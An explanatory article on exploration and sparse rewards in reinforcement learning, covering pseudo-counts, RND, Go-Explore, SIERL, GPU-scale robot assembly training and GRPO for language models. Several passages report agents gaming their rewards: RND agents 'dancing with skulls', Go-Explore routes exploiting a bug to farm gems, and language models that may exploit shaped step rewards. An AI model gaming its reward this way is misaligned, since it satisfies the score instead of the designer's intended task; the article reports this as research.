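An agent that sees the game as images can't simply count its visits, because it rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". They trained a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens the agent has seen so far. If ρ is the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ is the probability afterwards, the pseudo-count is

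N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If learning from a screen raises its probability from 1% to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is about 10, as if the agent had seen the screen ten times. If the probability jumps from 0.0001% to 0.1%, the pseudo-count is about 0.001, so the screen is practically new. Similar screens share counts, because learning from one also makes the others more probable.

The bonus for a screen with pseudo-count N was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.016 when N is 10. Within 50 million frames, a DQN agent with this bonus consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms. One run was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames, while the original DQN had scored zero after 200 million.

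### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation (RND), the method Burda and colleagues introduced, measures novelty without a model of how probable each screen is. It uses two neural networks. The target network f has random parameters that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ learns to produce the same numbers from the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

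i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's numbers have no meaning in the game and only give the predictor something to learn. The predictor learns them best for the kinds of screens it has seen often, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen.

Burda and colleagues also estimated future bonuses separately from future points. In their preferred version, the value of future points ends at "game over", but the value of future bonuses continues into the next game. Ending the value of bonuses there too might make the agent avoid a dangerous jump even if there was a new room behind it. If the value of points also continued, the agent could exploit this by collecting an easy reward near the start, losing the game on purpose and repeating.

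PPO with RND averaged 8,152 points after 1.97 billion frames, compared with 4,753 for an average human. Another experiment averaged 7,570 points after 1.6 billion frames. One of its runs visited all 24 rooms and once completed the first level, scoring 17,500. An experiment with about 16 billion frames averaged 10,070.

The bonus worked to some extent even when the agent never received the game's score as a reward. In the best version of this experiment, four of five runs achieved a best score of 6,700. Looking for new rooms led the agent to score because it had to collect keys, which earn points, to open the doors. It didn't reach that score consistently, since collecting the same key again soon stopped being new.

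RND rarely led the agent to finish the first level. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last two doors need two keys, so the agent has to leave two easier doors closed and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty bonus was too small to offset that loss, and the agent saved enough keys only by accident.

### Noise and dancing with skulls

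A bonus for prediction errors can attract an agent to anything unpredictable. If the agent earns more reward when it wrongly predicts the next screen, it could keep earning reward by watching a television that shows random static, because it can never learn to predict static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Burda and colleagues tested a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen in *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the other room, so the prediction error never disappeared. The agent averaged only 400 points.

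RND avoids this trap because it doesn't require predicting what happens next. The target network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor can in principle learn it. But a television that kept showing new pictures could still attract an RND agent, or one that counts visits, since every picture would be a new screen.

RND also creates an unintended incentive. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began risking a life for no points by jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent has seen fewer of them than of safe situations.

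*Go-Explore* mentions milder examples, such as agents that explore dead ends or jump constantly because they can reach some positions only in the air. It suggests a final stage of training on the game's score alone, once the bonus is no longer needed.

### Losing the way back

*Go-Explore* attributes the limited success of exploration bonuses to two failures, which it calls detachment and derailment.

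Detachment occurs when an agent loses track of a promising area. Suppose it starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, and then happens to enter the eastern one. By the time it has explored the whole eastern maze, it has probably forgotten how to get through the western one. The unexplored half of the western maze still offers a large novelty bonus, but to reach it the agent must cross the explored half, where it has already used up the bonus that could have guided it.

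Derailment occurs when an agent tries to return to a promising state but random exploration takes it off the route. If the route requires 500 exact actions and the agent has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, it arrives in only 0.7% of attempts. Reducing the randomness only partly helps, because the agent then discovers too little, as Salimans and Chen found.

### How Go-Explore works

The Go-Explore algorithm separates returning from exploring. It groups similar states into "cells" and stores one state for each cell, together with the actions that led to it. In the 2019 version, it shrinks each screen to a greyscale image of 11 × 8 pixels, and screens that look the same at this size belong to the same cell. The algorithm starts with only the game's opening state and repeats four steps:

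1. Choose a stored state, usually favouring cells that it has visited less often.
2. Return to that state without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Store every new cell. If a cell is already known, replace its route if the new one has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) mostly chose states to explore from with a probability proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier rounds of exploration that visited the state's cell. This is almost the same formula as the count-based bonus, but it determines where exploration starts instead of adding to the reward.

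The easiest way to return to an earlier point in the game is to save the state of the emulator (the program that runs the game) and restore it later. This rules out derailment, and the stored states prevent detachment. Exploration then needs no neural network, but it produces only a fixed list of actions, which fails if the game behaves slightly differently. The researchers therefore used the best routes as demonstrations and trained a policy backwards from their ends, as Salimans and Chen had done with a human recording. They added random disturbances to the game during this training.

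In 2019, exploration without domain knowledge solved the first level in 57 of 100 runs, each 1.2 billion frames long. The trained policies averaged 43,763 points. The average rose to 666,474 when the cells instead recorded the player's position, room, level and keys. The final policy still received only the screen as input, but a person had chosen the features used to guide exploration.

In the published version of the later paper, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) also tested an agent that couldn't restore the emulator. It learned a policy for returning to stored cells, guided by intermediate goals along the best known route. The table compares its score with the earlier results.

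| Method | Average score | Game frames | Restored the emulator | Used domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | 0 | 200 million | No | No |
| DQN with pseudo-counts, 2016 | 6,600 (best run) | 100 million | No | No |
| PPO without a bonus, 2018 | 2,497 | 1.97 billion | No | No |
| PPO with RND, 2018 | 8,152 | 1.97 billion | No | No |
| Go-Explore, 2021 | 43,791 | 30 billion | Yes | No |
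| Go-Explore, 2021 | over 1.7 million | about 20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Go-Explore with a policy for returning, 2021 | 97,728 | about 12 billion | No | Yes |

These scores are old and don't show what the best current methods can do. RND was still in use in 2024, though, when *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* combined it with PPO for experiments on the same game.

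Go-Explore without domain knowledge used about 15 times as many frames as the main RND experiments, but the extra frames probably don't explain most of the difference in score, since RND averaged only 10,070 after 16 billion frames. Domain knowledge alone doesn't explain Go-Explore's higher scores either, since Ecoffet and colleagues cite a count-based agent that scored 12,240 with the same information about position and keys.

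A simulated robot arm provides a more direct comparison. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for succeeding. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. PPO with a count-based bonus found none in 2 billion, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and earned bonuses for touching the object. It never learned to grasp reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment. Go-Explore's exploration phase, which could restore the simulator to earlier states, reliably found ways to reach all four shelves within 20 million frames. Training a reliable policy from these solutions took hundreds of millions of frames or more and succeeded in 198 of 200 runs.

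Thorough exploration also finds more ways to exploit the score. In 51 of the 57 runs from 2019 that solved the first level, the highest-scoring route used a bug that held the player in a treasure room where 1,000-point gems kept appearing. The researchers excluded these routes before training the policy.

Another drawback of exploring a perfectly predictable copy of the game is that the algorithm can settle on a route that works only there. *Go-Explore* gives the example of crossing a busy highway. If the cars always move in the same way, the algorithm can find a lucky route between them and choose it over a longer one across a bridge, even though no policy could follow the lucky route safely once the traffic varied.

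### Results on other games

Progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* was a poor predictor of progress on other games. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues added several bonuses to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and trained every agent for 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge* and then used the same settings for other games.

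On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonuses clearly beat ε-greedy exploration. The pseudo-counts from 2016 reached about 5,000 points and kept up with newer methods, including RND. But a method's performance there didn't predict its performance on other games where exploration is hard. In most of these, ε-greedy did about as well as the bonuses, and in *Gravitar* it did considerably better. On games where exploration is easy, bonuses generally didn't improve the score, and pseudo-counts often lowered it.

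The comparison is somewhat unfair to RND, because Ali Taïga and colleagues used its bonus without the separate value estimates and trained for about a tenth as many frames as Burda and colleagues. However, the original RND results were uneven too. RND raised PPO's average from 0 to 1,859 in *Venture* and from 105 to 8,666 in *Private Eye*, but made little difference in *Solaris*. In *Pitfall!*, PPO found no positive reward with or without RND.

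Go-Explore also had trouble with *Pitfall!*. In 2019, without domain knowledge, it explored 22 rooms and found no reward, probably because many different situations in the game look almost identical and were grouped into the same cell. When given the room number and the player's position as domain knowledge, it visited all 255 rooms. The later version adjusted the size of its small images during exploration and averaged 6,954 points without domain knowledge, slightly above the human average of 6,463.

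### Search-based exploration in 2026

*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* presents SIERL, a method based on the idea of returning before exploring. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses a subgoal at the edge of the area it knows. It uses its learned policy to go there, then heads for the main goal. It can switch early if it reaches a state it has hardly visited. SIERL adds no bonus to the reward and doesn't need to restore a simulator.

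SIERL measures how familiar a state is by multiplying N/(N + 1) over all the states on the path to it, where N is the number of visits to each. If the path has 20 states and the agent has visited each 10 times, the familiarity is 0.15. After 100 visits to each, it is 0.82. A long path therefore takes more practice than a short one before its end counts as familiar. Among the less familiar states, SIERL favours those the agent has already practised reaching, and those with a low estimated cost from the start and to the main goal.

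The experiments used small grid worlds, with ten runs per method. In three hallways that required an exact sequence of moves, SIERL reached the main goal about as reliably as an agent with a novelty bonus. In a maze of four rooms, it did worse than that agent. The abstract's claim that SIERL outperforms the main alternatives at reaching the main goal is therefore too strong. SIERL's clearest advantage was in reaching other, randomly chosen places, which it did better than every other method in the two larger worlds.

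SIERL depends on exact visit counts, so it works only with a limited set of distinct states and actions. The paper suggests replacing the exact counts with pseudo-counts, which would let the method work in continuous environments. The designer also has to set the familiarity threshold and the length of each phase for each environment.

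## When more trials work better than a shaped reward

A designer can keep the sparse reward and let the agent practise more, instead of adding rewards or bonuses. This became much more practical when simulators moved from ordinary processors (CPUs) to graphics processors (GPUs), which can run thousands of copies of a robot at once. The developers of Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs both the physics and the learning on one GPU, report that it is 100 to 1,000 times as fast as CPU-based training, a figure cited in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) used Isaac Gym to train 4,096 simulated copies of a football robot at once.

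### Fewer hours, the same number of trials

*LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a software library for training simulated robots to walk and move like people, gives speeds for a humanoid robot called the G1. The last column shows how long 500 million steps would take, which is the number of steps in the longest football training runs in 2019.

| Hardware | Steps per second | Time for 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|
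| CPU, one copy | 1,957 | 3 days |
| CPU, eight copies | 14,263 | 9.7 hours |
| GPU, many copies | up to 654,222 | 13 minutes |

The GPU is 334 times as fast as the CPU running one copy, but the agent needs just as many episodes. If it succeeds once in a million episodes and each lasts 400 steps, the average wait falls from 2.4 days to 10 minutes. At one success in a trillion episodes, the average wait on the GPU is 19 years. In the chain where every mistake ends the episode, each extra choice doubles the number of episodes a random player needs, so a 334-fold speed-up lets it get through only about eight more choices in the same time.

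Running many simulations in parallel doesn't make individual episodes faster. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), Isaac Gym simulated 16,384 copies of a robot hand on one GPU at a combined 150,000 steps per second, or about nine steps per second for each hand.

Published speeds are hard to compare because some exclude learning time. The 150,000 steps per second cover only the simulation, whereas *Isaac Lab* (2025), the paper on Isaac Gym's successor, divides the number of steps by the total time for simulation and learning. By that measure, Isaac Lab ran a robot-hand task at over 900,000 steps per second on eight GPUs, or about 113,000 per GPU. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* looked at 47 papers that named a GPU simulator and found that 19 didn't even give the number of copies.

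### Twenty assembly tasks with one reward

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested how well a sparse reward works with this much practice. The 20 tasks in AlphaNIST come from a test board designed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A simulated robot arm has to insert pegs and connectors, mesh gears and thread nuts, and some of the parts are only 4 mm across. A single policy learned all the tasks. Its input was a set of points on the surfaces of the parts and the robot, with no label identifying the task.

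The reward at each step was

r = s − c (‖a‖² + ‖v‖² + ‖τ‖²)

Here s is 1 if the part is within 1 mm of its final position and 0 otherwise, and success ends the episode. The rest is a control penalty, in which a is the action, v the speeds of the robot's joints, τ the forces turning them, and c a fixed weight. The penalty discourages violent movements but contains no information about progress, so before the first success the robot can only learn from it to move less.

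For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with a dense reward. It added a reward for keeping the gripper close to the centre of the part and another for turning the part the right way, each multiplied by 0.01. All policies started their episodes from stored states ranging from loose parts to almost finished assemblies. The program more often chose states from which the policy succeeded about half the time.

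With about 64,000 parallel simulations per run, the success rates during training were as follows.

| | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all 20 tasks | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| A separate policy for each task (average) | 81.4% | 78.3% |

Every run had the same amount of practice, so each separate policy practised its task 20 times as much as the shared policy practised each task on average. With the sparse reward, the shared policy still did better. The biggest differences were in three tasks with small parts. The separate policies completed these in at most 0.3% of attempts from random positions because they couldn't reliably pick up the parts. The shared policy had probably learned to grasp from the easier tasks.

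Training the shared policy also took only 410 GPU-hours, compared with 16,100 for the 20 separate policies combined. Most of this difference comes from training one policy instead of 20, but each separate policy still took about twice as many GPU-hours as the shared one.

### More practice at every update

Zhang and colleagues then varied the number of parallel simulations and tested the shared policies on a fixed set of starting states.

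| Parallel simulations | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38.6% | about 12% |
| 4,000 | 78.9% | about 12% |
| 256,000 | 97.4% | 77.4% |

All these policies trained for 25,000 rounds, with 32 steps per simulation in each round, so running more simulations increased the total amount of practice. The total rose from about 0.8 billion steps with 1,000 simulations to 205 billion with 256,000. At the robot's 25 steps per second, those totals equal one year and 260 years of continuous work. The number of updates stayed the same, so each update used 256 times as much experience.

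The dense reward also did better with more simulations, but it took 256,000 to reach about the same success rate as the sparse reward with 4,000. When the program chose starting states with equal probability, success with 256,000 simulations fell to 84.3% for the sparse reward and 34.3% for the dense one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dense reward may favour different partial solutions for differently shaped parts. One behaviour of the robot trained with the sparse reward shows how this could happen. It sometimes picked up a peg by the middle, put it down and grasped it again near one end, so that the rest of the peg was free to go into the hole. The dense reward is higher when the gripper is close to the peg's centre, so it favours the first grasp, which the robot has to give up to insert the peg.

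The dense reward may also have discouraged the robot from finishing, because the robot receives it at every step and success ends the episode. If each of the two added terms can reach its full 0.01 per step, a robot that holds a part in the right orientation for the full 15 seconds receives up to 7.5 without discounting, compared with 1 for completing the task. The separate policies had the same incentive and still averaged 78.3%, so it can't fully explain the shared policy's 17.8%.

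In another experiment, the robot had to assemble up to ten parts in one episode, in any order, and received the reward only when all of them were in place. Policies trained for this succeeded in 99% of episodes with one part and 84% with ten. If success on each part were independent of the others, 84% would mean a success rate of about 98.3% per part. In one episode, the robot moved a distant USB connector closer, assembled a rod, and then came back to insert the connector.

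### Limits of the AlphaNIST comparison

The stored starting states gave the robot much of the help that a shaped reward usually provides. Zhang and colleagues explain that starting from a nearly complete assembly lets the robot practise finishing it before it can do the whole task. From those states, the robot succeeded often enough to learn, which it probably wouldn't have done if every episode had begun with a loose part on the table. In *A Balanced Data Diet*, removing the starts near the target reduced success at inserting a rod to zero.

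More practice doesn't make up for a poor choice of starts either. With about a million simulations of the nut-and-bolt task in *A Balanced Data Diet*, the agent reached only 5% success when starts were chosen by the error in its value estimates, compared with 70% when they were chosen by success rate. Training took about 128 hours.

The comparison also covers only one dense reward, with one set of weights. Zhang and colleagues took the weights from OmniReset. In that work, Yin and colleagues used a shaped reward to train separate policies for three tasks, and these policies succeeded in 90–95% of simulated attempts. A different weighting might have worked better for the shared policy. Potential-based shaping might have avoided the conflict between collecting bonuses and finishing the task, but AlphaNIST doesn't include it.

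For separate policies, the sparse reward was ahead by only three percentage points, and the dense reward may have been better on the hardest tasks. The lowest success rate among the separate dense policies was 45.0%, for threading a 4 mm nut, which the separate sparse policy almost never completed. However, the 45.0% includes attempts that began close to success, so the real difference may be smaller.

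All of AlphaNIST's results come from simulation, and high success there doesn't guarantee success on a real robot. When Yin and colleagues transferred their policies to a real arm with cameras, it inserted a peg in 85% of attempts, screwed in a table leg in 56% and inserted a drawer in 15%. The camera-based drawer policy had succeeded in 84% of attempts in simulation.

### A reward of −1 per step

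The sparse reward can also lead to better behaviour in much smaller experiments. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm with two joints to move its fingertip to a target. They compared three rewards:

- A guiding reward of 1 per step on the target, and otherwise minus the distance to it.
- A contact reward of 1 per step on the target and 0 elsewhere.
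- A reward of −1 per step until the fingertip stopped on the target, which ended the episode.

If every step earns −1 until the agent reaches the target, the reward doesn't indicate which direction to move. But the agent can only improve its return by arriving sooner, and the designer doesn't have to define progress.

Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with −1 per step. But after 500,000 training steps, the agents trained with −1 per step reached the target in the fewest steps. The table shows the average number of steps agents took to reach the target, over 30 training runs for each reward.

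| Reward | Large target | Small target |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 56.9 | 70.2 |
| Contact | 49.6 | 72.4 |
| −1 per step | 18.5 | 43.0 |

The agents trained with −1 per step also stayed on the target longer. With the large target, they scored about as well on the guiding reward as the agents trained with it, and with the small target they scored better.

The reward may not explain the whole difference, because the episodes differed too. With the guiding and contact rewards, every episode lasted 1,000 steps. An agent that arrived after 50 steps spent the other 950 practising how to stay on the target. With −1 per step, the agent immediately began another approach, so it practised the skill that the table measures more often.

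### Counting lucky successes before training

The −1 reward worked only if the untrained agent reached the target often enough. Vasan and colleagues therefore counted how many times a random policy succeeded in 20,000 steps, and found that this count predicted how well agents would learn. The count depended heavily on the time limit, after which the program moved the agent to a new starting position.

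| Time limit in steps | Reaching a large target | Reaching a small target | Swinging a ball into a cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.4 | 11.7 | 47.2 |
| 100 | 26.6 | 9.5 | 17.8 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 10.7 | 5.7 | 0.6 |

Short limits helped here because an agent that got stuck soon restarted from a new position. On the line of 50 squares, a time limit had the opposite effect, because every restart took the agent back to the far end. A high count of successes can also be misleading. With a one-step limit, the random policy still reached the large target 54.4 times, but it must have started right next to the target each time. Those successes would teach the agent little about reaching the target from farther away.

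Vasan and colleagues decided that ten successes in 20,000 steps were enough for learning. Their agent learned from batches of 256 stored steps, so at this rate about one batch in eight contained a success. They then used this rule to choose time limits for four real robots that learned from camera images. A robot arm reached its target 13.0 times with a six-second limit and 7.8 times with a 30-second limit.

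All four robots learned their tasks in 60,000 to 160,000 training steps, which took a reported 1.1 to 4.4 hours of movement, not including resets. The robots only had to move towards an object until it filled enough of the camera image, so the result doesn't show that harder tasks are practical. The chosen settings also all passed the threshold, so the robot experiments don't show whether learning fails below it. *Montezuma's Revenge* would fall far below it, since random play finds the first reward only 0.04 times in 20,000 steps.

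### Starting with a policy that already succeeds sometimes

A designer can also raise the hit probability by starting the agent with a better policy, and language models depend on this. Yang and colleagues describe a model's answer as an episode in which each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) and the reward usually comes only at the end.

If the correct answer is a particular sequence of ten tokens, each chosen from 50,000, a randomly initialised model would produce it about once in 10^47 attempts. If earlier training has raised the probability of each correct token to 80%, the model succeeds in about 11% of attempts. Developers therefore train a model first to predict text, then usually to imitate good answers, before using reinforcement learning.

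With a capable starting policy, more trials can be very effective. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a language model to research questions by searching documents. Live web searches were slow and expensive, so they built local collections of documents for the model to search instead. This cut the time spent waiting for searches from 186 seconds per attempt to 0.8 seconds, and their cost from $4,548 to $17.52. In tests on the live web, the model answered 27.5% of questions correctly before training, 38.2% after training on the local collections, and 35.4% after training on the live web.

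Demonstrations can also give a robot a better start, but a few of them may not be enough. Yin and colleagues tested three methods that each used 100 demonstrations: the curriculum built from them, reinforcement learning combined with imitation, and a reward for following the demonstrations. All three learned parts of the tasks but had trouble when objects could start anywhere in a large area, where OmniReset did much better. OmniReset also had a far wider range of starting states, so the experiment doesn't show that demonstrations are useless. Yin and colleagues expect that adding them to OmniReset would speed up learning.

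### When a language model fails every attempt

Even a well-trained model has problems that it almost never solves. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem, learns only from groups that contain both a success and a failure. With K attempts and a probability p of success, the chance of such a group is

1 − (1 − p)^K − p^K

| Probability of success | Groups of 8 with a useful comparison | Groups of 64 with a useful comparison |
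|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | nearly 100% |

A model can average 50% and still learn nothing from any group if it always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half.

The simplest remedy is to make more attempts. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.1%), a group of 64 is about eight times as likely to contain a success as a group of 8, but it also takes eight times as much compute. This can work for a problem that the model occasionally solves, but not for one that it never solves.

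Training on easier problems makes better use of the same number of attempts. It can also make harder problems learnable if the gap in difficulty isn't too large, as it did for the small transformer that Huang and colleagues studied.

Hints can help with a problem the model still can't solve, if it does better with them than without. The designer also has to check that the model can later solve the problem without hints, because success with a hint doesn't guarantee that.

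Another remedy is to reward individual steps of the reasoning. Yang and colleagues describe models that learn to score these steps from human judgments, which can reward a good beginning even when the final answer is wrong. To avoid paying for human labels, some researchers instead let the language model finish the answer many times from each step and count how often the answer is right. This produces no useful signal if every attempt fails. Yang and colleagues also cite a study that found such automatic labels often worse than human ones. Both methods are forms of shaped reward, which the model may learn to exploit.

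### Does learning from scratch still have a place?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. He points out that GPT-6 Astra, which learned partly from first-person videos and recordings of people controlling robots, can already perform basic robot tasks without further training. But he doesn't think imitation is enough, because robots trained this way are still unreliable and people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task.

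Zhang and colleagues argue for starting from scratch by comparing AlphaNIST with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and surpassed programs that had used them. A person who demonstrates a task also influences how the robot does it, and a two-fingered gripper may need techniques that wouldn't occur to someone used to working with human hands. AlphaNIST's robot found several, such as turning a small nut by tapping it on one side.

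*Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained* (Jin, 2026) also argues that pretraining is not enough and calls for a shift towards learning from more experience. A robot can learn this way and still start with a better policy, and Vedder too wants robots to learn much of what they do through reinforcement learning. The disagreement is about whether human examples are the best way to get the first successes.

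Pretraining is clearly worthwhile for language models, because random text almost never contains a correct answer. For robots, its value depends much more on the task. A simulator can place a peg halfway into its hole so that even an untrained robot sometimes succeeds, but this is only useful if the skill transfers to the real world. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the policy to a real robot without changes, but that this approach works less well for many other tasks.

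AlphaNIST doesn't settle the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their policy with one that had first learned from human examples. Yin and colleagues tested demonstrations, but they used 100 per method, which is very few compared with the large-scale imitation Vedder has in mind.
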